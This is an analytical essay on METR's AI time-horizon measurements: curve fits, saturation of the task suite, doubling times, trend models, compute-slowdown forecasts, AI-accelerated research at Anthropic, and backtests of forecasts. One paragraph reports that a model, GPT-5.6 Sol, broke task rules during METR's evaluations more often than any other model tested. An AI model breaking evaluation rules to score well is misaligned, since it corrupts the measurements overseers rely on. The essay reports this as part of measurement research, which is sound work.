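A logistic curve that falls steeply near a model's 50% time horizon predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success on a task and the model succeeds in only 90% of attempts, flattening the whole curve improves the fit a great deal. The flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so a few mistakes on trivial tasks can raise a strong model's 50% time horizon.

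Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% time horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Barry then tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that follow the average success rate at each length. For Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% ones by a factor of two. Time horizons for most other models varied less. To compare the methods, he left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate a separate steepness for each. That method gives Opus 4.6 a time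 horizon of a little over eight hours.

METR also made a mistake in fitting the curves, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. The fitting program included regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. The penalty lowered β, which sets the steepness, and so made every curve too flat. That raised the 50% time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so growth looked slightly too fast. Correcting the mistake reduced recent time horizons by up to 20%.

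Most of the alternatives Barry examined lower the 50% time horizons of recent models, but usually leave them inside METR's intervals. Adding all the reductions together would be wrong, because some correct the same problem. For instance, the curve with a common steepness already gives Opus 4.6 a lower horizon, and correcting it for noise lowers that horizon by only another 6%. After that correction, Barry's main methods all put Opus 4.6 at about 7 to 8 hours on the full suite and about 5 to 5.6 hours on the private tasks.

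### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

On METR's chart, growth from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as growth from 30 minutes to five hours because both are tenfold, but the two steps may not require the same improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether they do, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks.

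They used item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student. A task counts as difficult if even capable models fail it, regardless of its length. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take, whereas METR's method assumes that difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of that time.

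The relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI was close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. A slight gain in ability could therefore move a model's time horizon through that range quickly, and going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 to 300. The models most affected had time horizons of 2–15 minutes, including models from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' revised time horizons lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

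Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both statistical models predicted success better than METR's method on all 12 measures, mostly because of the AI models with short time horizons. For the strongest AI models, the three methods gave almost the same curves.

This does not undermine the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's line therefore describes steady growth in a general measure of ability quite well, even where its values in minutes are questionable.

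For extrapolation, the difficulty of longer tasks matters more than the flat stretch in the past. No task in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, so we can't tell from these data how difficulty rises after that. Even if ability keeps improving at its usual rate, time horizons could shoot up if 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, or stall if they are much more difficult. Either change would look like a break in the trend, and we couldn't predict it from how straight the line has been so far.

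### Why high-reliability horizons are harder to pin down

A simple model of how agents fail gives a fixed relation between time horizons at different success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, an essay listed in the notes to the AXRP interview with Rein. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of getting through two hours is then the chance of getting through the first multiplied by the chance of getting through the second, so

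P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

A model's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, h. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The time horizon at any success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), so the 80% time horizon is always about a third of h and the 99% time horizon about a seventieth.

Actual success rates fall more gradually. The 50% and 80% time horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by a factor of four, and Barry's figures imply about 12 hours and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a factor of ten. The Weibull curve, which Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's data and Barry included among his alternatives, allows for this:

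P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k equal to 1, this is Ord's model. With k below 1, failures become less frequent as a task goes on. The average over many tasks can show this pattern even if each task has a constant failure rate, because some tasks are much harder than others. The hard ones cause failures even at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the average success rate up at long lengths.

METR's data contain strong signs of such differences. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts at tasks of the same length were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would agree about 60% of the time, but in fact they agreed 83% of the time.

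In the next table, each curve has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves also have an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes, which requires a Weibull k of about 0.49.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Logistic | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 seconds |

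The logistic and Weibull curves give closely matching time horizons for success rates up to 90%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost three. Assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon more than thirty times as long as the logistic curve's. Telling these curves apart would require accurate measurements of rare failures, which faulty tasks also cause. If a scoring mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect model cannot score above 99%.

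Even the 80% time horizon is disputed. METR (2026) calls it something of an afterthought in the original analysis and thinks a more flexible curve would measure it better. Barry found that other reasonable curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models, and that correcting for noise in task lengths might add about 20%.

Jonas Moss argued the opposite in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), concluding that METR's 80% time horizons are about ten times too long. His model uses a single number for how much a task's difficulty for AI differs from what its length predicts. Barry replied that this number also includes errors in the estimated task lengths, so the model treats some of the noise as real differences in difficulty. If Moss were right, dates on the 80% line would be 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at the recent pace.

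### What happens when models solve most of the suite

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 task suite. The suite was saturated, meaning the best models solved most of its tasks and few were left to tell the models apart.

For a logistic curve with a given steepness, the information one attempt gives about the time horizon is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance but only 0.02 at 98%, so an attempt at an easy task gives less than a tenth as much information. A strong model's estimated time horizon therefore depends mostly on the longest tasks. Once the model succeeds on most of those too, we can estimate where its success rate starts to fall, but only very roughly where it reaches 50%.

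*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Its time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, because the suite has enough tasks to show that a model can do several hours of work but too few to show what it cannot do.

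METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends so much on how rule-breaking is scored that a single number can mean little. METR detected more rule-breaking by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. When METR counted the rule-breaking attempts as failures, which is its usual practice, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours.

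The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgment relies partly on the trend, it can't be used to test whether the trend continued.

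Longer tasks would reduce saturation, but they are hard to create and to time. Cotra doubts that time horizons still work as a measure once tasks take several weeks. Most one-hour tasks can't be split among several people because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide up a month-long project. The hours one person would need are then a weaker measure of the project's difficulty. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time that a large team would need instead.

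Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged in the title of their November 2026 update that abilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The added tasks extend what METR can measure, but the results depend on estimated lengths and scorers' opinions.

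## Whether the pace has changed and which curve fits

Errors in METR's measurements affect individual time horizons much more than the slope of the line. Yet METR's reported doubling time fell by almost half between March 2025 and November 2026, from seven months to 3.6. Over five years, that is the difference between about nine doublings and about 17, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the change is real and whether it will last.

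### The published doubling times

The first row of the table comes from METR's March 2025 paper and the last from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. The rest come from January 2026, when METR introduced TH1.1 and compared it with the original suite.

| Task suite | Frontier models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 2019 to February 2025 | 212 days | 171–249 | 3.3-fold |
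| TH1 | 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| TH1.1, with TH1 readings before 2023 | 2019 to November 2025 | 197 days | – | 3.6-fold |
| TH1 | 2023 to November 2025 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| TH1.1 | 2023 to November 2025 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
| TH1 | 2024 to November 2025 | 109 days | – | 10-fold |
| TH1.1 | 2024 to November 2025 | 89 days | – | 17-fold |
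| TH1.1 and TH2 together | Public models, reported November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10-fold |

METR's best-known doubling times are seven months, then about four, then 3.6. These figures cover different periods and different tasks, so the decline doesn't by itself show steady acceleration. On TH1.1, METR found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which is shorter than the one it reported ten months later.

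Unlike doubling times, drifts add up, so we can compare them to separate the effect of new tasks from the effect of new models. On TH1, the drift was 1.29 a year over the whole period and 1.53 for models since 2023. On TH1.1, it was 1.94 for models since 2023. Looking only at later models accounts for 0.24 of the total rise of 0.64, and changing the tasks accounts for 0.40, so the new suite explains more than 60% of the drop in doubling time from seven months to four. For models since 2024, the drift rises from 1.29 to 2.86, and the new tasks explain only a third of that rise. The split is approximate because METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models on TH1.1, so the two suites' lines are not fitted to exactly the same models.

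METR thinks the added tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so it views the faster figure as measuring a slightly different trend, not as a correction of the slower one. It prefers the new suite, but it did not choose tasks by a strict rule that would make either slope the true one.

Task horizons have grown faster since 2024, even when measured on the same tasks, but estimates over such short periods are unstable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, using the same task suite and a few more models, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the two years combined.

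The estimate for a single model can also change how much progress appears to have sped up. On TH1.1, the time horizon doubled every 5.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.2 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. If we replace Opus 4.6's published 12 hours with Barry's lowest estimate, 5.3 hours, the second doubling time becomes 4.8 months and most of the speed-up disappears.

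### One line, two lines or a curve

A straight line still fits the whole record from 2019 fairly well. When METR replaced its older readings with TH1.1 readings where available, the overall doubling time stayed the same, but the line fit slightly less well. GPT-4's reading had fallen and the newest models' readings had risen, as would be expected if the trend were bending upward.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tests for a bend more thoroughly. It uses four measures of ability: METR's time horizons on TH1.1, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date.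 It judged the curves by repeated backtests, adding one more AI model to the data each time. The main test used forecasts up to six months ahead.

On three of the four measures, including time horizons, two straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example. These models started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

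The two-line result relies partly on hindsight. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line because no reasoning models existed to fit it to. Several curves that bend upward also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not give a precise new rate. The backtests also used such short lead times that they provide little evidence about which curve to trust five years ahead.

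Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

The date of the break is also uncertain. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 16 points a year afterwards. That break came five months before o1, so reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation. Epoch AI points out that several things changed at about the same time, as companies gave models more computing power to use while answering and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

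A short forecast stays fairly accurate despite a break of this size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch's index, extends the trend as of September 2024, chosen as the worst starting date for the forecast. The forecast underestimated later progress only slightly, though the error would grow the further ahead it looked.

The way METR converts difficulty into hours is unlikely to have produced the bend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability without that conversion, and their estimates follow METR's time horizons almost exactly, so they show the same bend.

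### Curves that agree about the past

With ln h as the logarithm of the time horizon and T as the date, the main candidates are:

Exponential: ln h = a + bT

Quadratic: ln h = a + bT + cT²

Power law: ln h = a + b(T − T₀)^p

Saturating: ln h rises along an S-curve towards a ceiling

On METR's chart, the exponential is a straight line, and growth that bends upward is superexponential. The quadratic bends upward if c is positive. The power law bends upward if p is above 1 and downward if p is below 1.

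METR prefers an exponential curve. In its March 2025 paper, the exponential fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts as an exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

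The early part of a logistic curve gives little information about its ceiling. If the ceiling is L, the growth rate at time horizon h is b × (1 − h/L), where b is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At a time horizon of 12 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours has reduced growth by 1.2%, and a ceiling of 100,000 hours has reduced it by 0.01%. METR's estimates of growth are uncertain by about 20% either way, so it could not detect either ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular forecast of a plateau, and an equally good reason not to treat steady growth so far as evidence that no plateau is coming.

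METR's comparison also stopped in March 2025, before most of the evidence for a faster pace, and did not include curves that bend only slightly. Jonas Moss tested some of these in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model of December 2025. He estimated task difficulty, model ability and the growth of ability over time together, whereas METR fits a line to time horizons it has already estimated. He tried the four curves above, and they predicted the results almost equally well. The table gives his average forecast for two milestones, with 95% intervals.

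| Curve | One-month time horizon | 125-year time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

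(Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours, day and night, instead of METR's 167 working hours. That would explain why his dates are later than those from METR's recent doubling times.)

The dates predicted by the exponential and quadratic curves are ten months apart for the first milestone and 31 months apart for the second. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none includes the difference between the curves. Moss also warns that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human completion times as exact.

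He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The data hardly changed his starting assumption about that date, so they contained almost no information about it. For the power law, the data favoured an upward bend over a downward one but could not rule out the saturating curve.

Commenting on Moss's analysis, a METR researcher suggested that including older models would help separate the curves, and guessed that an exponential and a power law with a slight upward bend would best fit the whole record. When Moss added them, the curves' scores came even closer together. But he found a visible kink in the data that no single smooth curve followed well. He had not tested two lines with a break between them, the shape that did best in Epoch AI's backtests.

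*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues for a plateau. It models ability as a combination of a base component and a reasoning component, each with its own curve. Within this model, S-curves fitted past time horizons far better than exponentials did, and the base component's growth peaked in November 2024. But the paper tests the curves on the same data used to fit them, and its model has more adjustable constants than METR's line. Extra constants of this kind misled forecasters in the backtests by Nagy and colleagues. The paper also acknowledges that its model assumes a plateau unless a new breakthrough adds another component. Reasoning models were such a breakthrough, so the forecast of a plateau depends on no others occurring.

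### The case for ever-faster doublings

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects growth to become superexponential. The main argument comes from the definition of a time horizon. An AI that did at least as well as skilled people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would never fall below 50%. A straight line on a logarithmic scale never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the line has to bend upward before that AI arrives.

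Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's March 2025 paper, accepts this argument in the January 2026 note but objects to using it to predict dates. It shows that the line must bend eventually, but not when or how sharply. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the last, but there is little data to set it. According to Kwa, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the first "automated coder", an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. A member of the project replied that a purely exponential trend gives 2035 with his other settings, and that the model also allows doublings to slow down, which can delay the date indefinitely.

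A simplified version shows why the parameter matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and each later one takes g times as long as the one before. The table shows the time needed for 14 doublings, which would take a 12-hour time horizon to about a century of full-time work.

| g | First three doublings | All 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.6 months | 78 months |
| 1 | 12.0 months | 56 months |
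| 0.95 | 11.4 months | 41 months |
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 31 months |

If g is 0.9, the doublings speed up so much that the time horizon reaches infinity after 40 months. Yet after three doublings, that curve is only about five weeks ahead of the straight line. An error of 25% in one model's time horizon moves its point by more than a month at this pace, so nobody could reliably tell the two apart from a year of data.

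Evidence can at least rule out superexponential curves that rise too quickly. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread started by tdo (2025) on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. This comparison does not rule out a superexponential curve that starts to bend later.

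### What slower growth in computing power would do

Because the data do not show which curve is right, a forecaster has to consider what would make the trend change. The most obvious possible cause of a slowdown is slower growth in computing power (compute), since companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on it forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how this slower growth would affect time horizons.

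They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute used for training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, A:

h = F(A × C)

Better methods come from research, and research needs compute for experiments, E. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of change of A = k × A^(1−δ) × E^λ

Here k, δ and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is k × E^λ / A^δ. Because A^δ is in the denominator, each further percentage improvement takes more experiments than the last. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ and A^δ must grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A must be λ/δ times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A settles at this rate within months because compute is growing so quickly.

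If training compute and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon grows at the rate

growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/δ) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons and so doubles their doubling time.

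If compute growth slows, companies have less compute for training than if the trend had continued, and they also find better methods more slowly because they can run fewer experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share their training methods, so A is the same and only C varies. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The evidence is limited because the researchers studied only two families and inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. The line also flattened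 somewhat at the top. If γ falls as models grow, time horizons would grow more slowly even with steady compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth continues at about the past rate until 2028 and then slows. With those projections, the model predicts that the 50% time horizon will reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the straight line implies. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

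The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings fall after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a milestone that still needs three doublings at that point arrives 21 months late, and one that still needs six arrives 42 months late. The delays also depend on the pace before the slowdown, which is about seven months per doubling in the model. At 3.6 months per doubling, the line reaches a working month in 2027, before compute growth is due to slow, so only longer milestones would be late.

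The model also does not fully explain the recent speed-up. OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly steady rate from 2018 to 2025, but time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. That could not have happened if the two growth rates were strictly proportional. Compute may still determine the long-run pace, but something else must have contributed to growth in those years.

### A temporary boost from reinforcement learning

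Some forecasters think that reinforcement learning caused the faster pace, and that its effect will fade. Companies used to devote only a small part of their training compute to it, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows fortyfold a year. Its share would rise tenfold a year and reach 100% after two years. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total.

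If this is right, the line should return to its old slope but stay at a higher level. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce time horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months, a lead that would take another two years to gain at the old pace. Forecasts that extended the faster slope would be increasingly too high, and forecasts that went back to the original March 2025 line would be too low.

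Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, which fits this account because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and that is easy in both fields. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review makes the same point about METR's updated chart and adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

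The timing is less favourable to the argument. Its proponents in early 2026 expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November 2026, 3.6 months, is still about half the old one, though it is longer than the 89 days METR found for 2024 and 2025. That difference might be the start of a slowdown, but it could equally come from the new tasks in TH2. Forecasts depend heavily on which pace holds, since another five doublings would take 18 months at the recent pace and almost three years at the old one.

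### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems can do a large part of AI research themselves, better systems lead to faster research, which leads to better systems. The model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out this feedback loop, the most important reason to expect faster growth, because it assumes that compute limits research and that additional researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference.

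METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, presents evidence that this has begun at one company. The assessment took more than eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models.

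METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

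When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the gap may exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Whether the pace seems to have changed also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public models alone could suggest that ability jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR's time-horizon chart covers public models, so it would show a speed-up in unreleased models late.

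So far, the chart does not show an acceleration. On TH1.1, time horizons doubled every 89 days in 2024 and 2025, a span that falls mostly within METR's baseline period for Anthropic. If a faster rise in the index means proportionally faster growth in time horizons, 1.4 times that pace would be a doubling every 63 days, and 1.9 times would be every 47 days. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 110 days. Both results may be right, because the tasks are different and a line fitted through several years of models responds slowly to a change in the latest year. But a forecaster should not yet halve the doubling time because of the Anthropic assessment.

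METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about the pace. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks that other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

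Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve fast enough to double the total growth rate on their own. That means improving three times as fast if the two sources had been contributing equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods had been contributing twice as much as compute. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

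Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12-fold. These figures are rough and depend heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute.

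Whether the faster pace continues depends on how fast this labour grows. In an extension of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, the long-run growth of methods depends on the growth rate of labour, not its amount. A single tenfold increase would speed up progress for a while, but the effect would fade as ideas became harder to find. The faster pace would last only if AI's contribution kept growing faster than the human workforce did. Cotra thinks it may well do so, because each new model can speed up research more than the last. She thinks that simply extending this feedback would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

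## How earlier time-horizon forecasts turned out

Enough models have come out since March 2025 to score short-term forecasts of time horizons, though it is too early to check five-year ones. Some of the short-term forecasts extend METR's trend line, and others are predictions people recorded before METR published its results.

### The March 2025 line against later models

The simplest backtest starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in METR's March 2025 paper, and doubles its 59 minutes every 212 days. OpenAI released GPT-5 164 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the line gives GPT-5 a time horizon of

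59 × 2^(164/212) = 101 minutes

On the TH1.1 suite, METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, 2.1 times the value on the line. That is 1.1 extra doublings, which puts GPT-5 almost eight months ahead of the line.

The table repeats the calculation for three later models and for a line that doubles every 131 days, or a little over four months. It gives only a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview because METR warned, when it added an early version of that model to its chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

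| Model | Measured (hours) | Seven-month line (hours) | Miss | Four-month line (hours) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.1-fold, 8 months | 2.3 | 1.5-fold, 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.2-fold, 8 months | 4.2 | 1.3-fold, 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.9-fold, 14 months | 6.1 | 2.0-fold, 4 months |
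| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 16 or more | 3.7 | At least 4.3-fold, 15 months | 8.5 | At least 1.9-fold, 4 months |

Every model's time horizon was above both lines. The line with a seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of about four within a year. Even the fastest slope in METR's 95% interval, a doubling every 171 days, predicts a time horizon of only four hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

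The four-month line did much better, but the comparison is unfair because METR published that slope in January 2026 and had fitted it partly to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only the last two rows test it on new data. A forecaster in March 2025 did have some reason to consider a faster line. A later revision of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024, though that estimate rests on very few models.

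METR also gave a much wider range in March 2025, saying it was fairly confident that time horizons would double one to four times a year. Starting from 59 minutes, that implies a time horizon of about two to 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes the 12 hours METR measured. But the range was wide enough that its top was seven times its bottom after less than a year.

### How much of the miss is measurement error

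The seven-month line looks better on the original task suite. There GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2.3 hours and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 4.8 hours, so the misses shrink to 1.4-fold and 2.0-fold, or three months and seven. Both forecasts fall inside METR's 95% intervals for those models. On TH1.1 they fall just below the intervals, which start at 2.0 hours for GPT-5 and 2.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. (METR's March 2026 correction later lowered recent readings by up to 20%, which would narrow these two misses a little.)

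For Claude Opus 4.6, the seven-month line is clearly below the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The four-month line is inside the interval for all three models. With Barry's lowest estimate, 5.3 hours, in place of the published 12 hours, the seven-month line is too low by a factor of only 1.7. Measurement error could therefore account for more than half of the miss on a logarithmic scale, but probably not all of it.

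A forecast can fall inside the interval around a model's estimated time horizon and still be wrong about growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 attempted the same tasks, so their estimates share some error, which cancels when we compare them. The intervals for the individual models therefore overstate the uncertainty about how much time horizons grew between the two.

The four rows are also far from independent tests. Each miss is measured from the same starting point, so it includes any lead over the line that earlier models had already built up. Measuring growth between neighbouring rows avoids this. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, time horizons on TH1.1 doubled every 188 days, slightly faster than the March 2025 line's seven months. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, they doubled every 62 days. Nearly all of that line's error therefore arose in two steps, one before GPT-5 and one between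 the two Claude models.

OpenAI's o3 accounts for much of the earlier step. It came out in April 2025, less than two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the line was at 70 minutes. METR first measured o3's time horizon at 92 minutes, and then at 121 minutes with TH1.1. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

Scoring only record-setting models also makes the line look less accurate. In the readings collected in tdo's thread, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 80 minutes, against 78 on the seven-month line. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, scored 113, against 120. Anthropic's models followed the line almost exactly for seven months before Claude Opus 4.5 departed from it. Record-setters are the right models to score because METR's line describes the frontier, but someone who had checked the forecast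 in September 2025 would have found little wrong with it. METR described growth over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

Under the random-walk formula, whether a fourfold miss in a year should have been surprising depends on the ratio of volatility to drift in AI progress. If that ratio is the same as for transistors, the typical log error after 346 days is 0.60, given a seven-month doubling time and six years of data. The log error for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.37, which is 2.3 times as large and should happen only a few times in a hundred. If the ratio is the same as for DNA sequencing, the typical error is 1.23, and the miss is ordinary. A forecaster who expected AI to progress as steadily as transistors would therefore have been too confident, unless much of the miss was measurement error.

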